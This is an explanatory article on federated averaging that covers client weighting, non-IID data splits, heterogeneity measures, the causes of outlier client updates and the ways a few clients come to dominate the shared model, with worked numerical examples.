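# Outlier clients in federated averaging and the weighting of clients by similarity

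## Federated averaging and clients whose data differ

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a server. The server combines the results into a new shared model, usually by averaging them, and the cycle repeats. Averaging works well when the clients hold similar data, but less well when a few hold data unlike the rest, because those few can change the shared model in ways that make it fit the other clients poorly. Some methods address this by giving a client less weight the further its result is from the others.

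Clients range from phones to hospitals. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes training across mobile devices, which can number in the millions, from training across organisations, which usually number in the dozens or hundreds but can be as few as two. Google trains next-word prediction for its phone keyboard across mobile devices, while members of the MELLODDY consortium train across organisations for drug discovery. An organisation can usually take part in every round of training, but a phone may take part only once, so the server often has no record of a phone's past behaviour to judge it by.

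### One round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the approach its name and proposed the averaging rule known as federated averaging, or FedAvg. It is still the main reference point for newer proposals such as *FedOUI* (2026). A round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers $w_t$.
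2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error, or loss, rises fastest), moves the model a small step the other way, and repeats until it has gone through its data a set number of times.
3. Client $k$ sends back its new model $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the client's update.
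4. The server averages what it receives and so obtains $w_{t+1}$.

In one of McMahan and colleagues' tests, 100 clients each held 600 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each client made five passes through its data in batches of ten, taking 300 steps between averagings. This local work is meant to reduce communication, which is slow and expensive on phones. When the researchers shuffled the images evenly among the clients, the model reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds with this setting, compared with 626 when each client took a single step per round.

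The average in the fourth step is a weighted one:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total. The two forms, averaging models and averaging updates, are equal because the weights add up to one. When only some clients take part in a round, $n$ is the total over those clients, as in the formula in *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026).

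### Why the weights follow the number of examples

The weights come from the goal. Suppose all the data lay in one place. One would then look for the model with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples. Grouping that sum by owner gives

$$f(w)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w),$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of model $w$ on client $k$'s examples. A client that holds 900 of 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.9 simply because 900 of the 1,000 terms are its own.

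McMahan and colleagues start from the case in which every client takes part and takes one gradient step using all its data. If $g_k$ is client $k$'s gradient, then $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}g_k$ is the gradient of $f$, so the server makes the same update it would have made with the pooled data. From the second step on, this equality no longer holds in general, because each client computes gradients at its own model and moves toward its own optimum (researchers call this client drift). FedAvg still uses the same weights, and the case for doing so was largely experimental. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from the same starting point on different small samples and averaged them, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. When the two models began from different starting points, the average was much worse than both.

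There is a statistical argument as well. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) derives weights $p_i$ for clients with $m_i$ examples each by minimising

$$\sum_i p_i F_i(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{m_i}.$$

The second term is smallest when the weights are proportional to the numbers of examples. If the constant $\lambda$ is very large, that term dominates and the result is FedAvg. If $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the client with the lowest loss gets all the weight. Weighting clients by size is therefore right when the only reason to trust one client more than another is that it has more data.

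Size weights are also right when the finished model will be used on cases in about the same proportions as the pooled data. Neither condition is safe to assume once clients differ. Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, doubt that treating all examples equally still makes sense then. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation Weighting of Federated Learning via Generalization Bound Estimation*, object that a count of examples does not reflect how noisy they are. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) raises the concern that size weights leave small sites under-represented when hospitals pool recordings of brain activity.

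An alternative to weighting clients by size is the uniform average, which gives every client the same weight and so aims at the average client instead of the average example. This can reduce error as well as improve fairness. In one test in *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026), uniform weighting ended with a lower error than size weighting. But a uniform average gives a client with ten examples as much influence as one with ten thousand, and the ten may be mostly noise.

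### How clients' data can differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Here, non-IID means that the source differs from client to client. Kairouz and colleagues treat each example as an input $x$ with a label $y$, and classify non-IID data by what differs between clients.

Labels may differ in frequency between clients. Photographs of kangaroos, for example, come almost entirely from clients in Australia or from zoos. The inputs may also differ, even when the correct label for a given input is the same everywhere. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) uses retinal images from hospitals in several regions, with different imaging devices, patients and clinical protocols. Similarly, things with the same label may look different from client to client. In winter, for example, parked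 cars are covered in snow in only some parts of the United States.

Clients may also label similar inputs differently. Two people can type the same first half of a sentence but intend different endings, so the correct next word for one is wrong for the other. Clients may hold different amounts of data, too. McMahan and colleagues treated each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client, which gave them 1,146 clients. Many of these roles have only a few lines, while a small number have a great many.

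These differences call for different treatments. If only the inputs differ, one model can in principle be right for every client. But if similar inputs have different labels on different clients, no single model can be right for all of them, and the choice of client weights only determines which clients it will be wrong for. Kairouz and colleagues suggest that some form of personalisation, meaning a separate model for each client, may then be essential. They also expect real data to combine several of these differences.

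Differences between clients' data are not always harmful. FedAvg reached its target accuracy in 41 rounds when the Shakespeare text was divided by role, but needed 192 when the researchers shuffled the same text and divided it equally. They guessed that the few roles with a lot of text made long local training worthwhile.

### Simulated splits

Real federated datasets are scarce, so most researchers divide an ordinary dataset among simulated clients, mainly in two ways.

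The older way to simulate clients whose data differ is to fix the number of classes per client. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients had only two digits. The same training took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on this split. The researchers called the split pathological and meant it as a stress test.

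The other way is to draw random shares that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how even the shares are. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each client draws its own mix of classes. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) uses another, in which a separate draw divides each class among the clients. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second version with five clients, in which a draw of 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03 sends 52% of a class to the second client and 3% to the fifth.

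With ten classes and a draw for each client, a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, whatever $\alpha$ is. What changes is the spread around that figure. The variance of the share is $0.09/(10\alpha+1)$, which gives two very different pictures:

| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a class's share | 21 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Chance that a single class fills more than half of a client's data | about 77% | practically zero |
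| An invented client with 1,000 images, largest class first | 660, 210, 90, 32, 8, and five classes with none | 175, 145, 125, 110, 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 45 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, a typical client's data comes mostly from one class. At $\alpha = 5$, it has examples of every class in somewhat uneven proportions. Actual splits depend on the procedure. *Orchestra* (2022) split CIFAR-10, a ten-class image collection, over ten clients at $\alpha = 0.1$. On average, a client held at least one image from 6.25 classes, and 4.87 classes each made up at least 1% of its data.

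Values of $\alpha$ are not always comparable across papers. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, multiply $\alpha$ by each class's overall frequency before drawing, so with ten equally common classes their $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to 0.1 in the table above. Papers also differ on which values count as severe. *Orchestra* labels 0.1 moderate, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* treats 0.5 as severe.

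The splitting procedure also determines whether size weights matter. When each class is divided among the clients by a separate random draw, a small $\alpha$ makes the clients differ in size as well as content. For ten clients and ten equally large classes, the standard deviation of client size is about 67% of the average size at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 13% at $\alpha = 5$. Part of a method's gain over FedAvg on such a split may come from the unequal sizes, a possibility that *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) raises about its own results. Hsu and colleagues instead gave each of their 100 clients exactly 500 images, and McMahan and colleagues' two-digit clients were also equal in size. On splits like these, FedAvg is the same as the uniform average, so a test cannot compare the two.

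A more basic complaint is that both kinds of split mainly vary the labels. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, call the Dirichlet split a one-dimensional stand-in for differences that have many dimensions in real federations. They compared it with a split that groups images by appearance, using the features of a pretrained vision model and no labels. On Tiny-ImageNet with ten clients, the two splits gave similar differences in labels (0.57 for Dirichlet at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.66 for the grouping by appearance, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions). The images differed much more under the grouping by appearance, which scored 146 on a standard distance between image collections, compared with 39 for Dirichlet and about 7 for a random split. They also point out that a label split does not work for segmentation, marking out regions within an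 image, because such an image has no single class.

Nguyen and colleagues think that splits with a fixed $\alpha$ often make training look faster and smoother than in real deployments. They recommend natural boundaries where possible, such as one client per writer or per hospital, alongside a Dirichlet split for controlled comparison. That seems right, though with natural splits researchers can't gradually make the hospitals more alike to see what happens.

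### A measure of heterogeneity

A split describes the data. Theory needs a number that describes what the data do to training, and the usual choice compares gradients. Take $h$ honest clients, meaning clients that follow the procedure, however odd their data may be. Let $\bar F$ be the uniform average of their losses. Heterogeneity at a model $w$ is then the mean squared distance of the clients' gradients from their average:

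$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla \bar F(w)\right\|^2 .$$

The heterogeneity is zero when all clients would move the model in the same direction by the same amount. Much of the theory assumes that it never exceeds some constant $G^2$, whatever the model's parameters are. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, call that assumption too restrictive, and a small example from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, shows why. Two clients fit a line $y=\theta x$ by least squares. The first holds the single point $x=1, y=0$ and the second the point $x=0, y=1$. Their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, the average is $\theta/2$, and the heterogeneity is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper bound. Yet $\theta=0$ is optimal for both clients, because it minimizes the first client's loss and the second client's loss is the same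 for every $\theta$.

Both papers therefore use a looser bound, $G^2+B^2\|\nabla\bar F(w)\|^2$, which lets the clients' gradients differ more when the model is far from its optimum and the average gradient is large. In the example, the bound holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$. Roughly, $G$ measures disagreement about where the best model lies, and $B$ measures differences in how steep the clients' losses are. Allouah and colleagues note that without some such bound, no meaningful guarantee is possible for robust rules, which replace the average and try to limit the effect of extreme updates.

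Even so, we can't tell from a single number which clients are responsible for the heterogeneity. For example, ten clients might have gradients that are plain numbers. If nine of the gradients are 0 and one is 10, the average is 1 and the heterogeneity is 9, with one client far from all the rest. The heterogeneity is also 9 if five are 3 and five are −3, but then the average is 0 and the clients form two groups of equal size with no outlier in either.

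FedAvg weights each client only by its number of examples, so a client whose update points away from all the others keeps its full weight in the shared model. The server cannot see the client's data, so it has to decide whether to reduce that weight without knowing whether the cause is a fault, an attack or an honest client with rare data.

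## What makes a client an outlier

An outlier client is one whose update lies far from most others in a round. Its data are not necessarily unusual, and its update does not necessarily make the shared model worse.

### Different data, distant updates and harm

Clients with very different data can send the same update. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, and a client's loss is half the average squared distance between $\theta$ and the values it holds. The client's gradient is then $\theta$ minus the average of those values. A client holding 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as a client holding 0, 0 and 15, so if both train on all their data in the same way, they send the same update in every round. Updates from larger models can reflect more of these differences, but even then an unusual dataset has little effect on the update if the model already fits it well.

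Distant updates can also come from ordinary data. A gradient averaged over $n$ independent examples has a typical random error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the error is ten times as large with ten examples as with a thousand. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that training on one example at a time causes trouble for robust rules even when all clients draw from the same source. Larger batches solve that problem, but they do not help when clients draw from different sources, and a client with only ten examples cannot use a batch larger than ten.

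A client can also be an outlier because it does more or less local work than the others. A client that makes $E$ passes through $n_i$ examples in batches of $B$ takes about $En_i/B$ steps, and if the server sets a time limit instead, faster devices take more steps than slower ones. Suppose two clients both hold the value 1, the shared model starts at 0, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. A client that takes one step reaches 0.1, and a client that takes ten reaches 0.65. The second update is more than six times as long as the first, although the data are identical and both updates point the right way. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows with a similar quadratic loss that when clients have different optima, FedAvg settles too close to the optima of the clients that take the most steps.

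A client's updates can also harm training without being far from those of other clients. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that add a small bias in the same direction every round. The bias is hard to detect in any one round, but it accumulates until training fails.

Whether an update is harmful also depends on whose loss is counted. Suppose nine clients hold the value 0 and a tenth holds 10. If the tenth client's update moves $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the loss of each of the other nine rises from 0 to 0.5, and the tenth client's loss falls from 50 to 40.5. The average loss over all ten still falls, from 5 to 4.5.

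### Causes of a distant update

The most benign cause of outliers is rare but valid data. A hospital's images reflect the patients of its region, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes, and a phone's data reflect the apps its owner uses. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) adds that honest clients' updates also differ because of device quality, sensor type and participation patterns.

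A different scanner can make a hospital's images look unusual even if its patients are typical. Models often do worse at hospitals whose imaging devices and populations differ from those in the training data, according to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. Giving such a hospital less weight would only make the model less suited to its scanner. It may be better to reduce the difference before training starts. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans from 71 sites, after each site had preprocessed its scans in the same way.

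Labels can be wrong, or they can be incomplete by design. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) considers medical sites that each annotate only some conditions. Training treats patients with an unannotated condition as negative examples of it, so every site's labels are systematically wrong for the conditions it leaves out. The existing method FedNoRo looks for clients with bad labels by the distribution of their losses and gives them less weight. *One Round Is All You Need* applies FedNoRo without the detection step, because this setting has no clean clients to separate from the noisy ones. Losses are also an uncertain guide because a correct label on an unfamiliar image can produce a high loss. *FedRG* (2026) instead examines how a client's examples are arranged in the model's internal representation.

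A client can be faulty for reasons unrelated to its data, such as a hardware failure that reverses the sign of a gradient. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, whether it is broken or hostile.

Some outlier clients are selfish, which places them between honest clients with unusual data and attackers. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a selfish client as one that alters its update so that the shared model will fit its own data better than honest averaging would allow. In a system that recognises physical activities, such a client might improve the model on walking and sitting at the expense of running and climbing. Its data are real, and it is not trying to damage the model. The motive depends on heterogeneity, because the same model would suit every client if all clients had IID data.

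Augello and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, on CIFAR-10 and on sensor recordings of human activity. In the main tests each client had data from only two classes. A selfish client could raise the model's accuracy on its own data by up to 39% and more than quadruple the variance in accuracy among clients. When 15 of the 50 clients were selfish, they worked against one another, and at high levels of selfishness they too ended up with a worse model.

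Augello and colleagues argue against excluding selfish clients, because the model would then do badly for people with similar data who took no part in training. Their server instead looks for updates much longer than the median and replaces each with an estimate of the client's honest update. With the threshold they chose, it caught every selfish client but also flagged some honest ones. They prove that a selfish update must be longer than the client's honest one to have any effect, but an honest client that took more local steps would also send a long update.

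A malicious client wants the model to fail, either in general or on chosen inputs. It can still resemble an honest client with unusual data because, as *DistFL* (2021) observes, poisoned data change a client's distribution and are therefore a form of non-IID data. *DistFL* proposes grouping clients by distribution so that the malicious ones end up in their own group, but the server still has to identify that group. *FLARE* (2025) describes a clustering method that treats the largest group as the honest one, which would class a hospital with rare patients with the attackers.

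### Why updates alone cannot settle the cause

Suppose the server has nothing to go on except the updates. The argument that it cannot always identify the cause has four premises:

1. The server cannot check how a client produced its update.
2. An update depends on the model the client received, the data it has on record and its training procedure. Whether the records are true plays no part in the calculation.
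3. An aggregation rule that receives the same updates produces the same model. If the rule makes random choices, it produces each possible model with the same probability.
4. There are situations that lead to the same updates but have different best models.

If all four premises hold, every rule fails to produce the best model in at least one of those situations. The first premise describes ordinary federated learning, the second and third are close to definitions, and the fourth needs an example.

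Ten clinics train a model that predicts, with a single number $\theta$, how much a treatment changes a blood value. Nine clinics recorded a change of 0 for all their patients, and the tenth recorded 10. In the rare-variant case, the tenth clinic treats people with an uncommon genetic variant, and the treatment really does change their blood value by 10. In the recording-error case, its patients are like everyone else's, but someone entered 10 where the true value was 0. Because the tenth clinic trains honestly on the same records in both cases, the updates the server receives in each round are also the same in both.

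If every clinic counts equally, the best single model is $\theta=1$ in the rare-variant case and $\theta=0$ in the recording-error case. The table gives the average loss above the best possible for three models the server might end up with.

| Final model | Excess loss if the variant is real | Excess loss if the records are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta=1$: the tenth clinic has its full weight of 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
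| $\theta=0.5$: its weight is 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| $\theta=0$: its weight is 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Halving the clinic's weight limits the worst error but leaves some error in both cases. Karimireddy and colleagues use the same construction, with attackers in place of the recording error, to prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm.

They also point out that if the model is flexible enough to fit all honest clients at once, those clients' gradients all shrink to zero near the optimum, and a client that keeps pulling in another direction stands out. This assumption excludes the rare-variant case as described, because at $\theta=1$ the nine clinics each have a gradient of 1 and the tenth has a gradient of −9. A larger model might fit all ten clinics if the patients' records included the variant. Otherwise, patients who look identical to the model need different predictions.

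Updates are still useful as evidence, because some are very unlikely to come from honest training on any plausible data. A server that knows recording errors are far more common than rare variants can also reasonably guess that the tenth clinic's data contains errors, but it cannot learn how common each is from the ten updates.

### Noise added for privacy

Different situations can be hard to tell apart even when their updates are not identical, because updates contain noise, and some federations add more on purpose. Under differential privacy, each client limits how much any one example can contribute to a gradient and then adds random noise, which makes it hard to infer from an update whether a particular example was in the data. Lower values of the parameter $\epsilon$ give stronger protection.

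Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, studied what happens to rare classes when the server also uses the coordinate-wise median, a robust rule that takes the median of the clients' values separately for each model parameter. Their hypothesis, which they call geometric indistinguishability, is that the noise scatters honest updates about rare classes until they overlap with attackers' updates, so it is hard to preserve the honest ones with the median.

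Ten clients trained a detector of network attacks. Without privacy noise, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, was 0.95. With strong privacy ($\epsilon=1$) the score was 0.74, and performance fell most on the rarest classes. The model detected 52.5% of the 80 Shellcode attacks and one of the five Worms attacks (20%). At $\epsilon=3$ it detected 80% to 100% of the Worms attacks. Initial runs at $\epsilon=1$ had an F1 score of only 0.007, largely because the learning rate was too high for so much noise.

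The results fit the hypothesis but do not really test it. The main runs all used the median, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the noise, and at $\epsilon=1$ the two classes did about as badly without attackers as with them. The clients also had IID data, so although some classes were rare, no clients were in the minority. Tory and colleagues did not test non-IID data, but they expect it to make things worse because fewer clients would hold the rare attacks, which is plausible.

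### Evidence from outside the updates

The server can get more evidence by keeping a small set of trusted examples and comparing each client's update with one computed from them. In *FLTrust* (2020), 100 trusted examples were enough to defend a digit-recognition model against the attacks tested, and the method worked well as long as the trusted data did not differ too much from the clients' data as a whole. That condition is the main difficulty for the ten clinics, because the server's update will disagree with the tenth clinic's in both cases unless the trusted set includes patients with the rare variant.

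In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) therefore give each group of similar clients its own trusted data. This requires knowing the groups, and in their benchmark tests they grouped clients by the most common class in each client's data, which a real server would not normally know. The method also needs more trusted data. When they divided one set of 100 digits among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy fell from 96% to 79%. On wildlife-camera images from three African regions, where the groups occurred naturally, plain FedAvg did better than either trust-based method, even under the two attacks they tried.

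If the server has a history of a client's updates, it can use it to identify some causes. Noise from the random choice of batches differs from round to round and tends to cancel out over time, and an occasional fault looks different from a lasting one. But a client with few examples trains on the same ones every round, so the sampling error in its data keeps shifting its updates in the same direction. The tenth clinic's history is also the same whether its patients are unusual or its records are wrong. And a client that has been honest so far may not stay honest. Augello and colleagues let clients be selfish for only a third of the training, and the effect was mostly visible when that was the last third.

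Knowledge of the sites is the most direct evidence. In the brain-tumour project, Pati and colleagues found annotation errors at site 48. During training they had noticed problems that had a large effect on the shared model's overall score, but they found this one only afterwards, when they looked for sites where the model scored unusually low on local data. A low score could equally have meant unusual patients, but people could see similar errors in a small sample of scans that the site had shared, which pointed to the labels. Judging by the average scores across the federation, the bad labels had not harmed the shared model. This kind of check is feasible with 71 hospitals if they agree to show some of their data, but not with a million phones.

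## How a few clients come to dominate the average

The server often can't tell why an update lies far from the others, but it can calculate how far that update moves the average. Let $p_j$ be client $j$'s weight, where all the weights add up to one, and let $\bar\Delta_{-j}$ be the weighted average of the other clients' updates. The full average is $(1-p_j)\bar\Delta_{-j}+p_j\Delta_j$, so client $j$ changes it by

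$$p_j\,(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta_{-j}).$$

This is the client's pull: its weight times its distance from the others. Doubling either one doubles the pull.

Suppose five clients send one-number updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0. The first four average 1.0, so the last client is 5 away from them. With a uniform weight of 0.2, its pull is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the average is 2.0, almost twice the largest of the other four updates. If the last client holds half of the data, FedAvg gives it a weight of 0.5. Its pull is then 2.5, and the average is 3.5.

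The formula also holds for a group of clients, with the group's total weight and average update. Several clients that differ slightly from the rest in the same direction can therefore shift the average as much as one extreme client, while outliers in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The formula doesn't limit how far one client can move the average. The last client can move the uniform average of the five clients to 100 by sending 496. With $K$ equally weighted clients, one client is always enough to move the average any distance, so the breakdown point is $1/K$, as *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) notes. This approaches zero as $K$ grows, which is why statisticians usually put the mean's breakdown point at zero.

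An honest client can't normally send 496, because its update comes from a limited number of training steps on real data. Its influence on the average can still be much larger than its data justify.

### Large and small clients

Large datasets are the most obvious reason that some clients dominate the average. Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, studied how this affects clients with small datasets. They divided 120,000 news articles on four topics among ten clients, using Dirichlet splits of varying severity. On each split they trained two classifiers with FedAvg: TextCNN, a small network with 2.7 million parameters, and DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with 66 million. For DistilBERT, the clients used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

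At $\alpha=0.1$, the smallest client held 118 articles and the largest 34,742. FedAvg therefore gave the largest client 29% of the weight and the smallest 0.1%. To shift the average as much as the largest client, the smallest would have to be almost 300 times as far from the others.

Naseer and Shoaib measured each client's accuracy on test articles about the topics in its own data:

| Split | Model | Average over clients | Worst client |
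|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.1$ | TextCNN | 86.6% | 54.5% |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | DistilBERT | 80.8% | 30.7% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | TextCNN | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | DistilBERT | 93.6% | 92.3% |

On the severe split, average accuracy was a poor guide to how well the model worked for the worst client. DistilBERT's average accuracy passed 75% by the fifth round, when the worst client's accuracy was still 2%. However, the larger model was sometimes better for the worst client. On a collection of tweets, also at $\alpha=0.1$, the worst client's accuracy was 18.6% with DistilBERT and zero with TextCNN.

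It is hard to say how much of this is due to size, because a small $\alpha$ also leaves clients with fewer topics. The measure may also exaggerate the contrast between splits. Clients with articles on all four topics share the same test set, so a shared model is equally accurate for all of them.

Naseer and Shoaib then tried to help the small clients by making the weights for the LoRA parameters proportional to $(1/n_k)^\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the smallest client gets about 1.8 times the weight of the largest, and with $\beta=0.5$ about 17 times. By this formula 0.1 is the milder setting, although they describe it as the more aggressive one. After 20 rounds, the worst client's accuracy was 20.5% with FedAvg, 19.6% with $\beta=0.1$ and 17.4% with $\beta=0.5$. The extra weight clearly didn't solve the problem, but the differences are too small to show that it did harm, because there was only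 one random seed and the worst client's accuracy under FedAvg swung between 15% and 32% from round 15 onwards.

They conclude that the small client's updates conflict with what the model has learned from the others. Another possible reason follows from the pull formula. In batches of 32, one pass through 118 articles takes 4 steps, while one pass through 34,742 takes 1,086. The smallest client's update is probably so short that extra weight mainly shortens the average and hardly turns it in that client's direction.

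More even weights can still help when client sizes differ less. In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, uniform weights raised accuracy by 1.37 percentage points on a split where the smaller half of the clients already had 43% of the weight.

### Client drift

Even with equal weights and equal amounts of data, a client can have too much influence because of the shape of its loss. Suppose two clients fit a line $y=\theta x$ by least squares. The flat client holds the point $x=1, y=0$, so its loss is $\theta^2/2$, with its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1. The steep client holds $x=3, y=30$, so its loss is $9(\theta-10)^2/2$, with its minimum at 10 and a curvature of 9. Their average loss is lowest where the two gradients cancel:

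$$\theta+9(\theta-10)=0,\qquad \theta=9.$$

The joint minimum is close to the steep client's own because the same error costs that client nine times as much.

If both clients train until they reach their own minima, they return 0 and 10, and the server averages these to 5 in every round. The average loss at 5 is 62.5, compared with 22.5 at the joint minimum. A fully trained client returns its minimum regardless of the curvature of its loss, so the flat client now determines half of the result instead of a tenth.

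With fewer local steps, the model settles somewhere in between. If the learning rate is 0.1, the flat client covers 10% of its remaining distance in each step and the steep client covers 90%. The steep client has almost finished after two steps, while the flat client keeps moving. Starting from 0, this gives:

| Local steps per round | Where the model settles | Rounds until it is within 0.1 of that point |
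|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 7 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 3 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 2 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 1 |

More local work saves communication but leads to a worse model. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (2021) describes this trade-off more generally. FedAvg may get near the optimum in fewer rounds than a method that communicates after every step, but never reach it. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) proves that, for quadratic losses like these, the end point always approaches the average of the clients' minima as the number of local steps grows.

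The example is also the worst of its kind. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculated how far the end point can be from the joint minimum when all losses are quadratic with curvatures between $\mu$ and $L$. For fully trained local models, the largest possible distance is

$$\frac{L-\mu}{2\mu L}\,\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the joint minimum. Here $\mu=1$, $L=9$ and the gradients are 9 and −9, so the limit is 4, exactly the distance from 9 to 5. If all clients have the same curvature matrix and do the same local work, there is no error at all, however far apart their minima are. A client with an unusual optimum therefore doesn't necessarily cause this kind of error.

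A smaller learning rate moves the end point back towards the joint minimum, but training takes longer. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) prove that drift can slow FedAvg down even if every client takes part and computes its gradients on all its data. They also measured this slowdown on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 20 of 100 clients taking part in each round. When they sorted the images by label before dividing them among the clients, a simple classifier needed 258 rounds to reach 50% accuracy with one local pass per round, 428 with five and 711 with ten. With twenty passes, it had still not reached 50% after 1,000 rounds. When 10% of each client's data came from a random mix instead, extra passes helped, and the number of rounds needed fell from 74 with one pass to 18 with twenty.

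### Unequal numbers of local steps

Drift disappears as the learning rate approaches zero. The error from unequal numbers of steps does not. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method FedNova, work out this error exactly for losses $F_i(w)=\tfrac12\|w-e_i\|^2$, where $e_i$ is client $i$'s optimum. All the curvatures are equal, so the clients would cause no drift error if they took equal numbers of steps. If client $i$ takes $\tau_i$ steps per round and the learning rate is small, FedAvg settles at

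$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\tau_i e_i}{\sum_i p_i\tau_i}.$$

A client's effective weight is proportional to $p_i\tau_i$, its assigned weight times its number of local steps. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted clients have their optimum at 0 and the tenth has its optimum at 10. If all ten take the same number of steps, the model settles at 1. If the tenth has a fast processor and takes nine steps while each of the others takes one, it takes half of all the steps, and the model settles at 5.

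This compounds the effect of size. When all clients make the same number of passes over their data, $\tau_i$ and $p_i$ both rise with $n_i$, so the effective weight grows roughly with the square of the number of examples. A client with ten times the data has about a hundred times the influence. In Naseer and Shoaib's severe split, the largest client would outweigh the smallest by a factor of about 80,000 instead of 294. These figures are rough because the formula assumes small learning rates, and updates stop growing in proportion to the number of steps once a client nears its optimum.

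For more general losses, Wang and colleagues prove that FedAvg ends up minimising an average of the clients' losses with weights proportional to $p_i\tau_i$ instead of $p_i$. The mismatch is harmless if all clients have the same loss function. Otherwise it can leave an error that neither more rounds nor a smaller learning rate removes.

### Few clients in a round

The clients that take part in a round may not be typical of the whole federation. Suppose 10 of 33 clients diverge from the rest in the same way, and the server draws 6 clients at random each round. The chance that at least four of the six are divergent is

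$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}\binom{23}{2}+\binom{10}{5}\binom{23}{1}+\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{33}{6}}=\frac{59{,}136}{1{,}107{,}568}\approx 5.3\%.$$

A divergent group that makes up 30% of the clients is a majority of those drawn in about 5% of rounds and ties with the rest in another 19%. If the draws are independent, the chance that the group is a majority in at least one of 20 rounds is about two in three.

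Numbers like these occur in medical research. *Election of Collaborators via Reinforcement Learning for Federated Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2024) uses scans from 1,251 patients divided among 33 participants. *Regularized Weight Aggregation in Networked Federated Learning for Glioblastoma Segmentation* (2023) suggests selecting, for example, 20% of the participants each round.

If the divergent clients send updates of 6 and the others send 1, the uniform average over all 33 clients is about 2.5. In a round with four divergent clients it is 4.3, and in the 9% of rounds with none it is 1. With a plain average, these swings tend to even out over many rounds. A rule that follows the majority has a more serious problem, because in some rounds the divergent clients are the majority.

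*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with attackers in place of divergent clients. If the server draws only one client per round, any attacker it draws fully controls that round. With $b$ attackers among $n$ clients, the chance of drawing no attackers in $T$ rounds is $(1-b/n)^T$, which soon becomes tiny. The paper therefore derives a number of clients per round sufficient to keep attackers in the minority throughout training with a chosen probability. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but rises steeply as the attackers' share of all clients approaches one half.

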